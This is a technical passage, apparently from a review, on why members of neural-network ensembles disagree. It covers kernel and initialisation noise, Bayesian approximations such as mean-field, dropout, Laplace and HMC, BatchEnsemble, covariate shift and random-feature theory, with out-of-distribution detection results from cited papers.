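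For linear models with Gaussian noise, Osband and colleagues proved that the method produces exact posterior samples, provided that each member trains with fresh random noise added to its labels and a suitable penalty on its trainable weights. The label noise is necessary even in a case with one training input. If the prior and noise variances are both 1, the posterior variance at that input is 0.5. Members that all fit the same label under the penalty have a variance of only 0.25, and label noise adds the other 0.25.

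In their main test, Osband and colleagues trained ensembles of 20 on grids of N by N cells, with N up to 60. The agent crosses the grid in N steps. Each move to the right carries a small penalty, and only an agent that moves right every time reaches the reward, so an agent that explores at random needs about 2ᴺ episodes to find it. Only the ensembles with fixed random networks scaled to the large grids, and their learning time grew roughly as N³. Pulling each member towards its own random starting weights gave little or no benefit, although in linear models that method also gives exact posterior samples.

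In a second task, the agent had to swing up a pole and balance it, and only the version with fixed random networks earned a positive reward. The fixed networks also made a large difference in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. These results show that adding the fixed networks improves exploration, but they don't directly measure disagreement on out-of-distribution inputs.

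This method can still be useful even though the wide-network formula implies that members keep some of their starting differences when every label is zero. Those differences may be small, and training in ordinary networks may erase them. Osband and colleagues point out that starting weights determine both the implicit prior and how well optimisation works. A separate fixed network lets a designer set the scale of the prior without disturbing the optimisation.

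### Noise in the starting function and noise in the kernel

In a network of finite width, the tangent kernel also depends on the random starting weights. Two members with the same starting function could therefore still disagree, because fitting the training data would change their predictions on new inputs differently. Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald (2022), in *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel*, separated this kernel noise from noise in the starting function.

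If a member's training stays close to linear in its weights, its prediction still has the form f₀(x) + q(x)(Y − f₀(X)), but q now varies between members. Setting f₀ to zero leaves q(x)Y, which varies only because of kernel noise. Giving every member the average kernel instead leaves only function noise, the variation due to f₀. The full variance also includes interactions between the two. Kernel noise and these interactions shrink roughly in proportion to 1/width, so function noise dominates in very wide networks.

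Unlike function noise, kernel noise depends on the labels. Suppose two members both start as the zero function, and the only training input has a correction weight at x of 0.4 in one member and 0.6 in the other. If the label is 1, they predict 0.4 and 0.6 at x. If it is 10, they predict 4 and 6, and if it is 0, both predict 0 everywhere. Kernel noise alone would therefore give an agent that has seen only zero rewards no reason to explore.

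Kobayashi and colleagues plotted both kinds of disagreement for a toy regression problem, using 300 networks with 512 ReLU units each. The training points formed a star in the plane, with targets of 1 and −1. Disagreement from function noise varied with an input's distance from the training points, while disagreement from kernel noise varied with the angle between the input and the training points, measured from the origin.

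The angle matters because a ReLU unit without a bias is active on one side of a line through the origin, so inputs in the same direction activate the same units. For inputs near the origin, Kobayashi and colleagues' formula for a single training point depends only on this angle. Kernel noise then produces no disagreement at a test input in exactly the same direction as the training point, even if the two are some distance apart.

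However, distance only roughly describes function noise. In the ReLU table, the standard ensemble's two variances, 3.92 and 1.04, come entirely from function noise, yet they differ even though the distance is the same.

### Removing one source of noise

Kobayashi and colleagues then removed each source from trained networks and used the variance of the members' predictions to detect OOD images. To remove function noise, they subtracted each member's starting output from its trained output. To remove kernel noise, they started every member from the same weights, subtracted the shared starting function, and added a different untrained random network to each member. The second method closely resembles randomised prior functions, except that the trainable networks all start from the same weights.

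The table gives AUROC in percent for ensembles of five members, trained on the full MNIST or CIFAR-10 training set. KMNIST contains handwritten Japanese characters, and LSUN contains photographs of scenes.

| Noise in the ensemble | MNIST: clothing | MNIST: letters | MNIST: KMNIST | CIFAR-10: house numbers | CIFAR-10: LSUN | CIFAR-10: CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sources | 97.4 | 93.0 | 99.1 | 55.7 | 88.4 | 55.7 |
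| Kernel noise only | 92.4 | 87.3 | 96.2 | 55.4 | 79.1 | 54.8 |
| Function noise only | 98.8 | 94.3 | 99.5 | 45.5 | 86.4 | 53.6 |

On MNIST, removing kernel noise improved detection on all three OOD datasets. It also raised test accuracy from 95.7 to 97.5 percent, so the members' disagreement was not the only thing that changed. On CIFAR-10, the standard ensemble was best on every OOD dataset. With function noise alone, AUROC on house numbers was below 50 percent, so the members tended to disagree more on CIFAR-10 images than on house numbers. These were small convolutional networks, and even the standard ensemble classified only 62.7 percent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly.

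Training set size also mattered. For ensembles of ten trained on only 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, removing function noise raised AUROC on house numbers from 51.6 to 56.2 percent but lowered it on LSUN from 78.9 to 69.1 percent.

Kobayashi and colleagues also trained ensembles of eight larger networks, WideResNet 28-10, on CIFAR-10. Removing function noise improved detection on most OOD datasets, the opposite of what helped on MNIST. However, they marked improvements as significant at p < 0.2, a lenient threshold, and with the usual classification loss, detection of CIFAR-100 images rose only from 83.0 to 83.1 percent. When they trained on CIFAR-100 instead, the gains on house numbers and two other datasets were 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points, no larger than the variation between runs. The initial noise can clearly affect detection, but there is no consistent pattern in these results that a designer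 could use to choose which source to remove.

### Estimating the variance without an ensemble

The wide-network formula also makes it possible to estimate an ensemble's variance without training one. Random network distillation is a cheap way to detect novelty. It trains one network to imitate a fixed random network on the training inputs, and treats a large imitation error on a new input as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. If u₀ is the first network's starting function and g is the fixed function, the error after training is

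[u₀(x) − q(x)u₀(X)] − [g(x) − q(x)g(X)]

Each bracket has the same form as the random part of an ensemble member. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proved that, at infinite width and with matching architectures, half the expected squared error equals the variance of a deep ensemble. In small experiments, the difference between the two shrank as the networks widened.

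Random network distillation never uses the task's labels, so the equivalence also shows that labels don't affect an infinitely wide ensemble's disagreement, just as they don't affect a Gaussian process's posterior variance.

Another method starts from He and colleagues' corrected ensemble, whose variance is Θ(x, x) − Θ(x, X)Θ(X, X)⁻¹Θ(X, x). The second term is what a wide network that starts as the zero function would predict at x if trained on the kernel values Θ(X, x) as labels. One network can therefore calculate the ensemble's variance at x, but a different x requires different labels. In *Contextual Similarity Distillation*, Zanger, Van der Vaart and colleagues (2025) therefore give the network a second input, the context, and train it to predict the kernel values for many contexts at once. To estimate the variance at a new input, they use that input as its own context.

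The tests used small greyscale images of digits, clothing, Japanese characters and letters, with each dataset in turn as the familiar one. The method's average AUROC was 96.6 percent, compared with 92.3 for an ensemble of three, 94.0 for an ensemble of fifteen and 94.4 for random network distillation. Using unlabelled images from the test distributions as contexts raised the method's average to 98.6 percent.

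The method detects out-of-distribution inputs better than the fifteen-member ensemble, which is encouraging for detection but weak evidence that it approximates ensemble variance accurately. Fifteen members give a noisy estimate of an infinite ensemble's variance, which may explain part of the gap. The method also departs from the theory by using only last-layer gradients for the kernel and relying on the network to generalise to new contexts. Either departure might happen to improve detection on these datasets.

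### Where the theory stops applying

The exact formula assumes infinite width, very small training steps and squared error, conditions that practical networks only approximate. When Kobayashi and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on 500 digits, the tangent kernel changed by 22 percent at a width of 512 and 4 percent at 4,096. *Quantitative Understanding of PDF Fits and their Uncertainties* (2025), on networks that model the internal structure of protons, likewise reports that the kernel's relative variation across random starts falls as the networks grow.

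A further problem in classification is that the tangent kernel can diverge instead of staying constant. The usual loss, cross-entropy, keeps falling as a network becomes more certain of the correct labels, so fitting them perfectly would require infinite logits, and the weights keep growing. In *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026) proved that a penalty on the distance from the starting weights prevents the divergence in sufficiently wide networks. They then trained a four-layer network to tell odd digits from even ones. The kernel diverged without the penalty and stayed almost constant with a small one. Label smoothing, which replaces a target probability of 1 with a slightly lower one, also stopped the divergence, but the kernel still changed noticeably.

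Unlike ordinary weight decay, which pulls every member towards zero, this penalty pulls each member towards its own random start, which preserves some of their differences. However, Plenk and colleagues found that the ensemble's approximate variance never exceeds that of a standard approximation to the Bayesian posterior, even when the starting functions have the tangent kernel as their covariance. The shortfall has the same form as in the example with one noisy label, where members that all fit the same label had a variance of 0.25 instead of 0.5.

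Disagreement from random initialisation also does not measure how the predictions would change with a different sample of training data. In the formula for f∞, every member shares the term q(x)Y, so errors in the labels shift all the members' predictions together. *Diagnosing Epistemic Uncertainty in Neural Operators* (2026) separates the two effects for networks that map one function to another. It varies both the training set and the initialisation, then calculates how much of the variation in error each explains.

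The theory's largest gap is feature learning. With a fixed kernel, a network can only reweight features it had at the start, whereas ordinary networks develop new features that depend on the labels. The theory therefore cannot predict whether separately trained members will learn the same features, as Shah and colleagues' networks did when they all relied on the digit and ignored the photograph. Kobayashi and colleagues' results on WideResNet suggest that initial noise can still affect disagreement in networks that learn features, but the researchers do not claim that their theory holds for these networks.

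## How does the method of approximating the posterior change disagreement?

The exact posterior cannot be computed in practice, so a Bayesian ensemble's members come from an approximation, which limits where they can differ. On a given input, they may disagree more or less than samples from the exact posterior would.

### How each method draws its members

- **Mean-field variational inference** gives every weight its own Gaussian, independent of the others. Training adjusts the means and variances to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between this distribution and the posterior. Each member is a fresh draw of all the weights, so members scatter around one solution, and no two weights can vary together.
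- **Monte Carlo dropout** trains one network while randomly switching off some of its units, and keeps doing so when it predicts. Each random pattern of active units counts as a member. Members share all their weights and differ only in which units are active.
- **The Laplace approximation** trains one network and then fits a Gaussian around its weights, narrow in directions where the loss rises steeply and wide where it is flat. Members differ mostly along the flat directions. Cheap versions ignore correlations between weights.
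- **Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC)** can in principle reach any weights with appreciable posterior probability, which makes it the standard reference for other methods. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran it on 512 specialised processors, and one sample could take as much computation as tens of thousands of passes through the training data.
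- **Deep ensembles** can have members in different loss basins, but each member is a single point in its basin.
- **BatchEnsemble** gives all members the same weight matrices, and each member rescales the rows and columns of those matrices in its own way.

A linear model with an exact posterior shows how much the choice of approximation matters. Let f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with a standard normal prior on each weight, and suppose the only observation is a label of 1 at (1, 1), with noise variance 0.01. This observation almost fixes w₁ + w₂ but gives no information about w₁ − w₂, which is the prediction at (1, −1).

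| Method | Variance at (1, 1) | Variance at (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior, HMC or full Laplace | 0.01 | 2 |
| Mean-field, or Laplace without correlations | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, dropping each weight 10 percent of the time | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Deep ensemble with weight decay that matches the prior | 0 | 0 |
| Deep ensemble without weight decay, starting variance 1 | 0 | 2 |
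| Deep ensemble without weight decay, starting variance 0.01 | 0 | 0.02 |

Under the exact posterior, w₁ and w₂ each vary a lot but in opposite directions, so their sum stays fixed. The mean-field approximation treats the weights as independent, which gives the output the same variance at (1, 1) and (1, −1). Fitting the label at (1, 1) therefore also shrinks the spread at (1, −1). The mean-field members disagree twice as much as they should at the training input and only a hundredth as much as they should at the unfamiliar one.

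Dropout adds even more disagreement at the training input. Repeating the observation a thousand times would not reduce it, because the dropout rate sets the size of the noise. As in the earlier linear example, the deep ensemble's disagreement depends entirely on weight decay and the starting weights. But a linear model has only one loss basin, so this example can't show the main advantage people claim for deep ensembles.

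### Lost uncertainty between clusters of data

Independence between weights can also hide a gap in the training data. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, studied fully connected regression networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Take two inputs p and q, and a third input r on the straight line between them. Foong and colleagues proved that, under any mean-field Gaussian, the variance of the prediction at r is at most the sum of the variances at p and q if either of these conditions holds:

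- the line passes through the origin, and r is closer to the origin than both p and q;
- the line crosses, at a right angle, the plane where one input coordinate is zero, and r is closer to that plane than both p and q.

If Monte Carlo dropout never drops the inputs, the variance is provably a convex function of the input. The variance at a point r on the line between p and q therefore cannot exceed the larger of the variances at p and q, wherever that line lies.

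Suppose the variance is 0.01 at each of two clusters of data. The variance between them can be at most 0.02 under a mean-field Gaussian that meets one of the conditions, and at most 0.01 under dropout, however wide the gap. A better optimiser or a different prior can't raise these limits, because the theorems cover every distribution of these two kinds.

An example with three fixed hidden units shows why. Let

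f(x) = w₁ReLU(x + 1) + w₂ReLU(x) + w₃ReLU(x − 1)

and suppose the data require f to be zero below −1 and above 1. Members can still disagree at 0 if each has output weights h, −2h and h, with its own random h. Each function is then a tent of height h between −1 and 1, and zero elsewhere. If h has variance s², the weights have variances s², 4s² and s². Drawing them independently with these variances still gives a variance of s² at 0, but it also gives 8s² at 1 and 26s² at 2, where the members should agree. The approximation can only restore agreement at 1 by shrinking the variances of w₁ and w₂, which removes the disagreement at 0 as well.

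Foong and colleagues then trained networks with 50 hidden units on two clusters of points in the plane. HMC and the corresponding infinitely wide network gave almost identical results, with much more disagreement between the clusters than within them. The mean-field and dropout networks were as confident between the clusters as within them. All the methods used the same kind of network, so the approximation must have removed the disagreement. However, exact inference does not guarantee disagreement in every gap. In D'Angelo and Henning's experiment with two rings of data, the ReLU prior produced too little disagreement even under HMC.

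Deeper networks remove the theoretical limit. With two hidden layers, both methods can come arbitrarily close to any continuous mean and any continuous, non-negative variance on a closed and bounded region. But training didn't produce these solutions. Foong and colleagues measured overconfidence by dividing the infinitely wide network's standard deviation by the approximation's at 300 points along the line through the clusters. Between the clusters the ratio was often about ten, and adding layers did not help. When they started training from a distribution with the right variance between the clusters, training removed that variance, so the training objective is at least partly responsible for the overconfidence.

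Farquhar, Smith and Gal defend mean-field methods for deep networks in *Liberty or Depth* (2020). They drew HMC samples from small networks and fitted two Gaussians to them, one with correlations between weights and one without. After two hidden layers, the Gaussian without correlations fitted about as well as the other. Foong and colleagues reply that the paper judged approximations by their fit to the weights and by classification benchmarks, not by the variance of the predictions. The two sets of results are compatible, because good mean-field approximations can exist in deep networks even if the usual training objective leads away from them.

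In active learning, where a model picks the inputs that people should label next, the lost disagreement can make the model's choices worse than random. Foong and colleagues started with five labelled points from a dataset on naval propulsion and added 50 more, each time choosing the point with the highest predictive variance. The table gives the final error on held-out data, on a scale where always predicting the average would score about 1.

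| Method | One hidden layer: chosen by variance | One hidden layer: chosen at random | Four hidden layers: chosen by variance | Four hidden layers: chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinitely wide network, exact inference | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Mean-field | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

With one hidden layer, the mean-field network never selected points to label from the clusters nearest the centre of the data, where its variance was too low. Dropout kept selecting points from clusters it had already sampled heavily, because more labels didn't reduce its variance there.

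### One loss basin or several

Mean-field, dropout and Laplace members all stay close to one trained solution. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, measured how much this reduces diversity. They trained three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, with test accuracies of 64, 71 and 90 percent, and compared samples drawn around a single trained network with networks trained from new random starts. They drew the samples by moving in random directions through weight space, by applying dropout, and from Gaussians fitted to the weights from the last stretch of training, with and without correlations between weights.

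They measured diversity as the share of test images on which a sample and the original network chose different labels, divided by the sample's error rate. The division is needed because making more mistakes can by itself increase disagreement. They also calculated two reference curves. If two networks are each right on 64 percent of images from ten classes and err independently, they disagree on 58 percent of images, which gives a score of 1.6. If random changes to the original network's labels lower its accuracy from 64 to 60 percent, the changed labels differ from the original ones on only 6.7 percent of images, which gives a score of 0.17.

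Samples from around one solution gained diversity mainly by losing accuracy. Independently trained networks were both accurate and diverse, although their errors were still far from independent. The difference between the two approaches was larger for harder datasets and more powerful networks.

Fort and colleagues also measured disagreement on SVHN's images of house numbers, using five members for each method. Their measure, like Lakshminarayanan and colleagues', sums over members rather than averaging, so it is five times the mutual information.

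| Source of the members | Disagreement on SVHN |
|---|---|
| Independent training runs | 0.384 |
| Random directions around one solution | 0.155 |
| Different moments in one training run | 0.153 |
| Gaussian with correlations | 0.087 |
| Gaussian without correlations | 0.034 |

Independent runs disagreed more than ten times as much as samples from the simplest Gaussian. They also disagreed more than the other methods did on familiar images, so these figures measure each ensemble's diversity but not how well its disagreement separated house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the gap between independent runs and the other methods grew as the corruption became more severe.

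Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, found that networks from the same basin made the same mistakes more often than networks from different basins. Disagreement cannot reveal these shared mistakes. In this study, two networks share a basin if the loss barrier between them is about zero. The barrier is the highest loss on the straight line between their weights, minus the average of their own losses.

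Confinement to one region of weight space only partly explains low disagreement. Fort and colleagues found curved paths of low loss between independently trained networks, and predictions changed along these paths while accuracy stayed nearly constant. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues compared several HMC runs with different starting points. By a standard test of whether separate runs cover the same range, a single run captured nearly all the variety in 91 percent of predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98 percent on a set of film reviews. HMC can therefore find diverse functions by moving through one connected region, whereas the local approximations in Fort and colleagues' experiments explored only a small neighbourhood of one solution.

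Samplers that use less compute don't necessarily explore as widely. Fort and colleagues tested one that repeatedly raises the learning rate to push a network out of its current solution. The networks from a single run were significantly less diverse than independently trained ones, probably because they shared a starting point.

### BatchEnsemble

BatchEnsemble tries to get an ensemble's benefits from little more than one network's parameters. If a layer has the shared weight matrix W, member i uses

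Wᵢ = W ∘ rᵢsᵢᵀ

where ∘ multiplies matching entries, and rᵢ and sᵢ are vectors that the member learns for itself. The weight in row a and column b is therefore multiplied by the a-th entry of rᵢ and the b-th entry of sᵢ. A member can't change one weight alone. In a two-by-two matrix, if it leaves three non-zero weights as they are, it must leave the fourth as it is too.

Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) prove in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* that BatchEnsemble can represent only a vanishingly small part of the sets of weights available to a deep ensemble. Its members' predictions could still differ, since a member could set some scaling factors to zero and rely on different units from the others. Whether training produces such differences is an empirical question.

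Zamyatin and colleagues trained ensembles of four ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 for 75 epochs, repeating each experiment with five random seeds. They tested the ensembles on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, on the most severely corrupted versions and on SVHN. The table gives the average mutual information in nats and the AUROC, in percent, for detecting SVHN images using the probability of the top class rather than disagreement.

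| Method | CIFAR-10 | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | SVHN | AUROC on SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | – | – | – | 89.3 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.022 | 0.088 | 0.122 | 88.4 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.176 | 0.277 | 92.4 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.010 | 88.8 |

BatchEnsemble's members hardly disagreed on any of the three sets, and its accuracy and detection were close to a single network's. It had 11.2 million parameters, compared with the deep ensemble's 44.7 million, but still took 61 minutes to train, compared with the deep ensemble's 75, because every member was trained on all the data. A version that rescaled the convolution filters in finer detail raised mutual information on SVHN only to 0.043.

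In a smaller experiment with fully connected networks on MNIST, the BatchEnsemble members almost always chose the same label on ordinary digits, corrupted digits and pictures of clothing. Their weights also pointed in nearly the same direction. The deep ensemble's members differed substantially in both respects. Zamyatin and colleagues note that the inventors of BatchEnsemble reported better results with wider networks and longer training, but those results did not include measures of disagreement.

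BatchEnsemble's mutual information was still five times as high on SVHN as on CIFAR-10. Even very small disagreement can rank inputs usefully, since AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A newer benchmark in *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) supports this. It used each method's own measure of epistemic uncertainty to detect OOD images. The table gives AUROC in percent for OOD images that resemble the training images ("near") and for those that do not ("far").

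| Method | CIFAR-10: near | CIFAR-10: far | ImageNet: near | ImageNet: far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 87.2 | 91.2 | 77.7 | 77.9 |
| Mean-field | 82.8 | 83.5 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 83.8 | 89.4 | 77.3 | 78.0 |
| Laplace | 86.8 | 90.1 | 78.5 | 82.1 |
| Deep ensemble | 90.1 | 92.8 | 78.3 | 82.0 |
| BatchEnsemble | 87.5 | 90.5 | 75.1 | 76.1 |

The amount of disagreement a method produces is a poor guide to how well it detects OOD inputs. On CIFAR-10, BatchEnsemble detected OOD images better than dropout did, although dropout's members had disagreed far more than BatchEnsemble's in Zamyatin and colleagues' tests. On ImageNet, the Laplace approximation matched the deep ensemble while staying near a single solution, though the ImageNet networks started from pretrained weights, which may have reduced the deep ensemble's diversity.

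Raina and Schmah's Bayesian networks show that disagreement can be poor at detecting out-of-distribution inputs when the approximation is unsuitable. They drew 500 members from a Bayesian ResNet-18 trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, with a prior based on pretrained weights. For detecting pictures of textures, AUROC was 56.4 percent with mutual information, which measures disagreement, and 96.9 percent with the entropy of the averaged prediction. For networks trained on 5,000 images of digits and tested on clothing, the two measures did almost equally well, at 93.8 and 94.2 percent. The difference might arise because the prior kept the CIFAR-10 members close to the pretrained weights, but the experiment didn't test this.

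### When a more faithful posterior predicts worse

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) found in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* that a better approximation to the posterior can give much worse predictions on unfamiliar inputs than a poorer one. They studied covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the correct label for any given input stays the same, as when a camera adds noise to a photograph.

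In MNIST, some pixels near the edge are black, with value zero, in every training image. The network multiplies the first-layer weights on these pixels by zero, so they don't affect any training prediction. If such a weight is independent of the others under the prior, its posterior equals its prior, and every member of an exact Bayesian ensemble draws a random value for it from that prior. Ordinary training with weight decay instead searches for the single most probable set of weights, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. With a prior centred on zero, this training pushes the unused weights to zero.

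Suppose noise with a standard deviation of 1 appears on 100 of these pixels, and each weight has a prior standard deviation of 0.1. In each posterior sample, the input to every first-layer unit changes by a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1, while in the MAP network it does not change.

In a linear model, averaging over members would cancel this noise, so it would increase disagreement without changing the average prediction. The noise doesn't cancel in a ReLU network. If a unit's input should be 0 but each member adds a random amount with a standard deviation of 1, the unit's average output is 0.40 instead of 0, and the error passes to the next layer.

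Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues proved that the same thing happens in any direction along which the training inputs never vary, such as (1, −1) in the linear example. In convolutional networks, the relevant directions are those along which small patches of the training images never vary. To test this explanation, the researchers added noise to MNIST test images along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least. This reduced the HMC ensemble's accuracy but hardly affected the MAP network's. Noise along the 50 most variable directions affected both about equally.

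The loss of accuracy can be large. An HMC ensemble of ResNet-20 networks was more than 5 percentage points more accurate than the MAP network on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, but on the most heavily pixelated images the ensemble was 44 percent accurate and the MAP network 69 percent. The next table gives accuracy, in percent, for fully connected networks trained on MNIST.

| Method | Ordinary digits | Gaussian noise | Changed brightness | Added stripe |
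|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 98.5 | 70.6 | 50.6 | 34.1 |
| Mean-field | 97.9 | 62.5 | 68.9 | 47.7 |
| HMC | 98.2 | 43.2 | 22.3 | 34.8 |

The mean-field network did better than HMC on all three corruptions because it approximates the posterior less well. As in the linear example, it can't give a combination of weights a wide spread while keeping the spread of each weight narrow. It can still reproduce the prior on pixels that are always black, since each of those weights is individually unconstrained.

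A deep ensemble averages several MAP networks, so its members all have weights near zero on unused pixels. They therefore ignore noise in those pixels, which protects their accuracy but also means that the noise doesn't make them disagree. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues found that networks trained without weight decay keep their initial weights on these pixels, but still handled corrupted digits well because standard initial weights are small. Larger initial weights reduced accuracy on most corruptions.

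These experiments measured accuracy, not disagreement, but the theory implies that exact posterior samples should disagree more on inputs that vary in these unused directions, which could help detect OOD inputs. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues report that HMC ensembles detect such inputs well despite their poor accuracy under shift. The random weights may therefore be preferable for OOD detection, but weights near zero would be better for labeling noisy images correctly.

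To improve accuracy, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues designed a prior with little variance in the directions where the training data hardly vary. For a convolutional network tested on digits with Gaussian noise, this prior raised HMC's accuracy from 32.7 to 58.3 percent. It should also make the ensemble members disagree less about the noisy digits.

### Do deep ensembles count as Bayesian inference?

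Researchers can use HMC to test whether deep ensembles approximate the posterior. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues compared the averaged predictions of several methods with HMC's. Deep ensembles came about as close as stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a sampler that adds random noise to gradient descent, and closer than standard variational inference. People call those two methods Bayesian because of how they are derived, but deep ensembles have at least as good a claim to the label if the criterion is how well a method reproduces the posterior's predictions.

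The same comparison also gives evidence against this view, because the deep ensembles' predictions were still distinct from HMC's, and under covariate shift deep ensembles behave like the MAP networks they consist of. The earlier objection that ensemble members sit only at the posterior's peaks also applies. In a small worked example in the tutorial *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020), an ensemble did better than simple variational inference, but its average and spread still differed clearly from those of a sampler like HMC.

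One possible remedy is to replace each member with a Bayesian approximation around its own peak. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) tested such combinations and found that, on in-distribution measures, plain deep ensembles did as well or better once they had enough members. The uncertainty around each peak may therefore matter little for familiar inputs, where the training data already constrain the predictions, but it could matter more in directions that the data don't constrain.

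An ensemble can also match the posterior's average predictions without matching its disagreement. In the linear example, the deep ensemble with weight decay makes the same average prediction as the exact posterior at every input, yet its members never disagree.

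## How do network size and mixed architectures change disagreement?

An ensemble of larger networks doesn't necessarily disagree more on unfamiliar inputs. A larger network can fit the same training data with many more settings of its weights, but training from different seeds may not reach more varied ones. In the earlier linear example, each weight that the data leave free keeps its random starting value and adds to the spread. But a network's prediction adds up the contributions of many hidden units, and the more units there are, the more their random differences can cancel.

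### Random-feature models

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2025), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, worked out the effect of size for random-feature models. Such a model computes

h(x) = (1/√D) Σᵢ θᵢ φ(ωᵢ, x)

A random-feature model has D features φ(ωᵢ, x) whose random parameters ωᵢ stay fixed, so training adjusts only the weights θᵢ. A network with one hidden layer is a random-feature model if training doesn't change its hidden layer. Each ensemble member draws its own features, starts with its weights at zero and trains on the same N examples. Dern and colleagues focus on models with more features than examples, which can fit every label exactly. Gradient descent from zero then reaches the exact fit with the smallest weights.

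With a single training input x₁ and label y, the trained model predicts

h(x) = y Σᵢ φᵢ(x)φᵢ(x₁) / Σᵢ φᵢ(x₁)²

where φᵢ(x) is short for φ(ωᵢ, x). Members differ because their features differ. As D grows, the ratio of the two sums approaches the same value in every member, so their predictions converge.

For example, suppose that the label is 1 and the features are Gaussian, with variance 1 at both inputs and a correlation of 0.5 between them. For any D above 2, the members' predictions at x then have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.75/(D − 2), which is 0.094 with ten features, 0.0077 with a hundred and 0.00075 with a thousand. A member with a thousand features has 999 independent directions in which its weights could change without affecting the fit, while a member with ten has nine. But training leaves the weights at zero in all those directions, so having more of them doesn't add disagreement.

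A model with infinitely many features would also predict 0.5. More generally, Dern and colleagues proved that an infinite ensemble of finite models makes the same prediction at every input as one infinitely wide model. The features must not have very heavy tails and must vary enough for every member to fit the labels, but they need not be Gaussian. ReLU features can fail the second condition, although smooth functions arbitrarily close to ReLU satisfy it. With a small penalty on the weights, the difference between the ensemble's prediction and the wide model's grows at most in proportion to the penalty.

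Because the members' average equals the infinitely wide model's prediction, their variance equals the expected squared difference between a member and that model. The variance therefore measures how much a member's prediction would change with unlimited capacity, which may have little to do with how much it would change with more data. This is consistent with what Abe and colleagues found: a larger network improves predictions on much the same images as an ensemble does.

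### When the variance matches a Bayesian posterior

For Gaussian features, the variance across members has an exact formula when D is greater than N + 1:

variance at x = σ²(x) · **y**ᵀK⁻¹**y** / (D − N − 1)

Here σ²(x) is the noise-free posterior variance of a Gaussian process whose kernel is the average product of a feature's values at two inputs. K is the matrix of kernel values among the training inputs, and **y** is the list of labels. In the example with one training input, σ²(x) is 0.75 and **y**ᵀK⁻¹**y** is 1, so the result is again 0.75/(D − 2).

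In one of their main experiments, Dern and colleagues used 6 training points and 200 features, which makes the denominator 193. With 2,000 features it would be 1,993, so the variance at every input would be about a tenth as large. Like changing the scale of the weight prior, this would require resetting a detector's threshold but would not change its AUROC. In this case, the ensemble ranks inputs exactly as the Gaussian process does, even when its disagreement is tiny.

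The size of the variance still has no direct Bayesian meaning. It depends on the labels, unlike a Gaussian process's posterior variance. Doubling every label quadruples the variance, and setting every label to zero makes it zero, as with the kernel noise that Kobayashi and colleagues isolated.

With other kinds of features, even the ranking can differ from the Gaussian process's. The formula requires a feature's values at the training inputs to be independent of the part of its value at x that they cannot predict. A ReLU feature max(0, ω · x) does not meet this requirement. If the inputs have p coordinates, the values of ω · x at more than p training inputs generally determine ω, and therefore the feature's value everywhere else.

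Dern and colleagues give a counterexample with one training input and one feature. The feature's value at the training input has a magnitude of 3 or 4 units, with equal probability. At test input A, the feature's unpredictable part is non-zero only when that magnitude is 3, and at test input B only when it is 4. Fitting the label involves dividing by the feature's value at the training input, so a smaller value amplifies the unpredictable part more. The ensemble's variance is therefore 16/9, or about 1.8, times as large at A as at B, although a Gaussian process could have the same posterior variance at both.

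Dern and colleagues also compared the two variances for ReLU features on a one-dimensional problem, using 20,000 models with 200 features each, and found substantially different patterns across the input range. They conclude that ensemble variance does not generally correspond to any conventional notion of uncertainty. It could still help detect OOD inputs, because its general formula contains σ²(x), multiplied by a second factor that can also vary with x. The ensemble variance is therefore zero wherever the Gaussian process has zero variance. How well it ranks unfamiliar inputs depends on the second factor, and the experiments did not measure OOD detection.

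The theorem does not cover networks that train all their layers, so Dern and colleagues tested such networks on 12,000 examples of Californian house prices. Once the members were large enough to fit the training data, the ensemble's predictions came close to those of a single large network, though the change was less sharp than for random features. Contrary to the theory, the errors of two large ensembles correlated much more strongly with each other than with those of a large single network. Dern and colleagues suspect that large networks are less stable to train, but they did not investigate this.

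### Averaging between and within networks

Kirsch proposes that a wide network behaves like an ensemble whose members have already been averaged. The argument starts with an ensemble of ensembles. Divide the members into equal groups, average the predictions within each group, and treat each average as one prediction. Mutual information then splits into two parts:

total disagreement = disagreement between groups + average disagreement within groups

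Suppose four members give class A probabilities of 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1. Their disagreement, measured by mutual information, is 0.37 nats. If they are split into two groups that each contain a 0.9 member and a 0.1 member, both groups predict 0.5 on average. The disagreement between groups is then zero, and all 0.37 nats lie within them. Someone who saw only the group averages would conclude that the members agreed.

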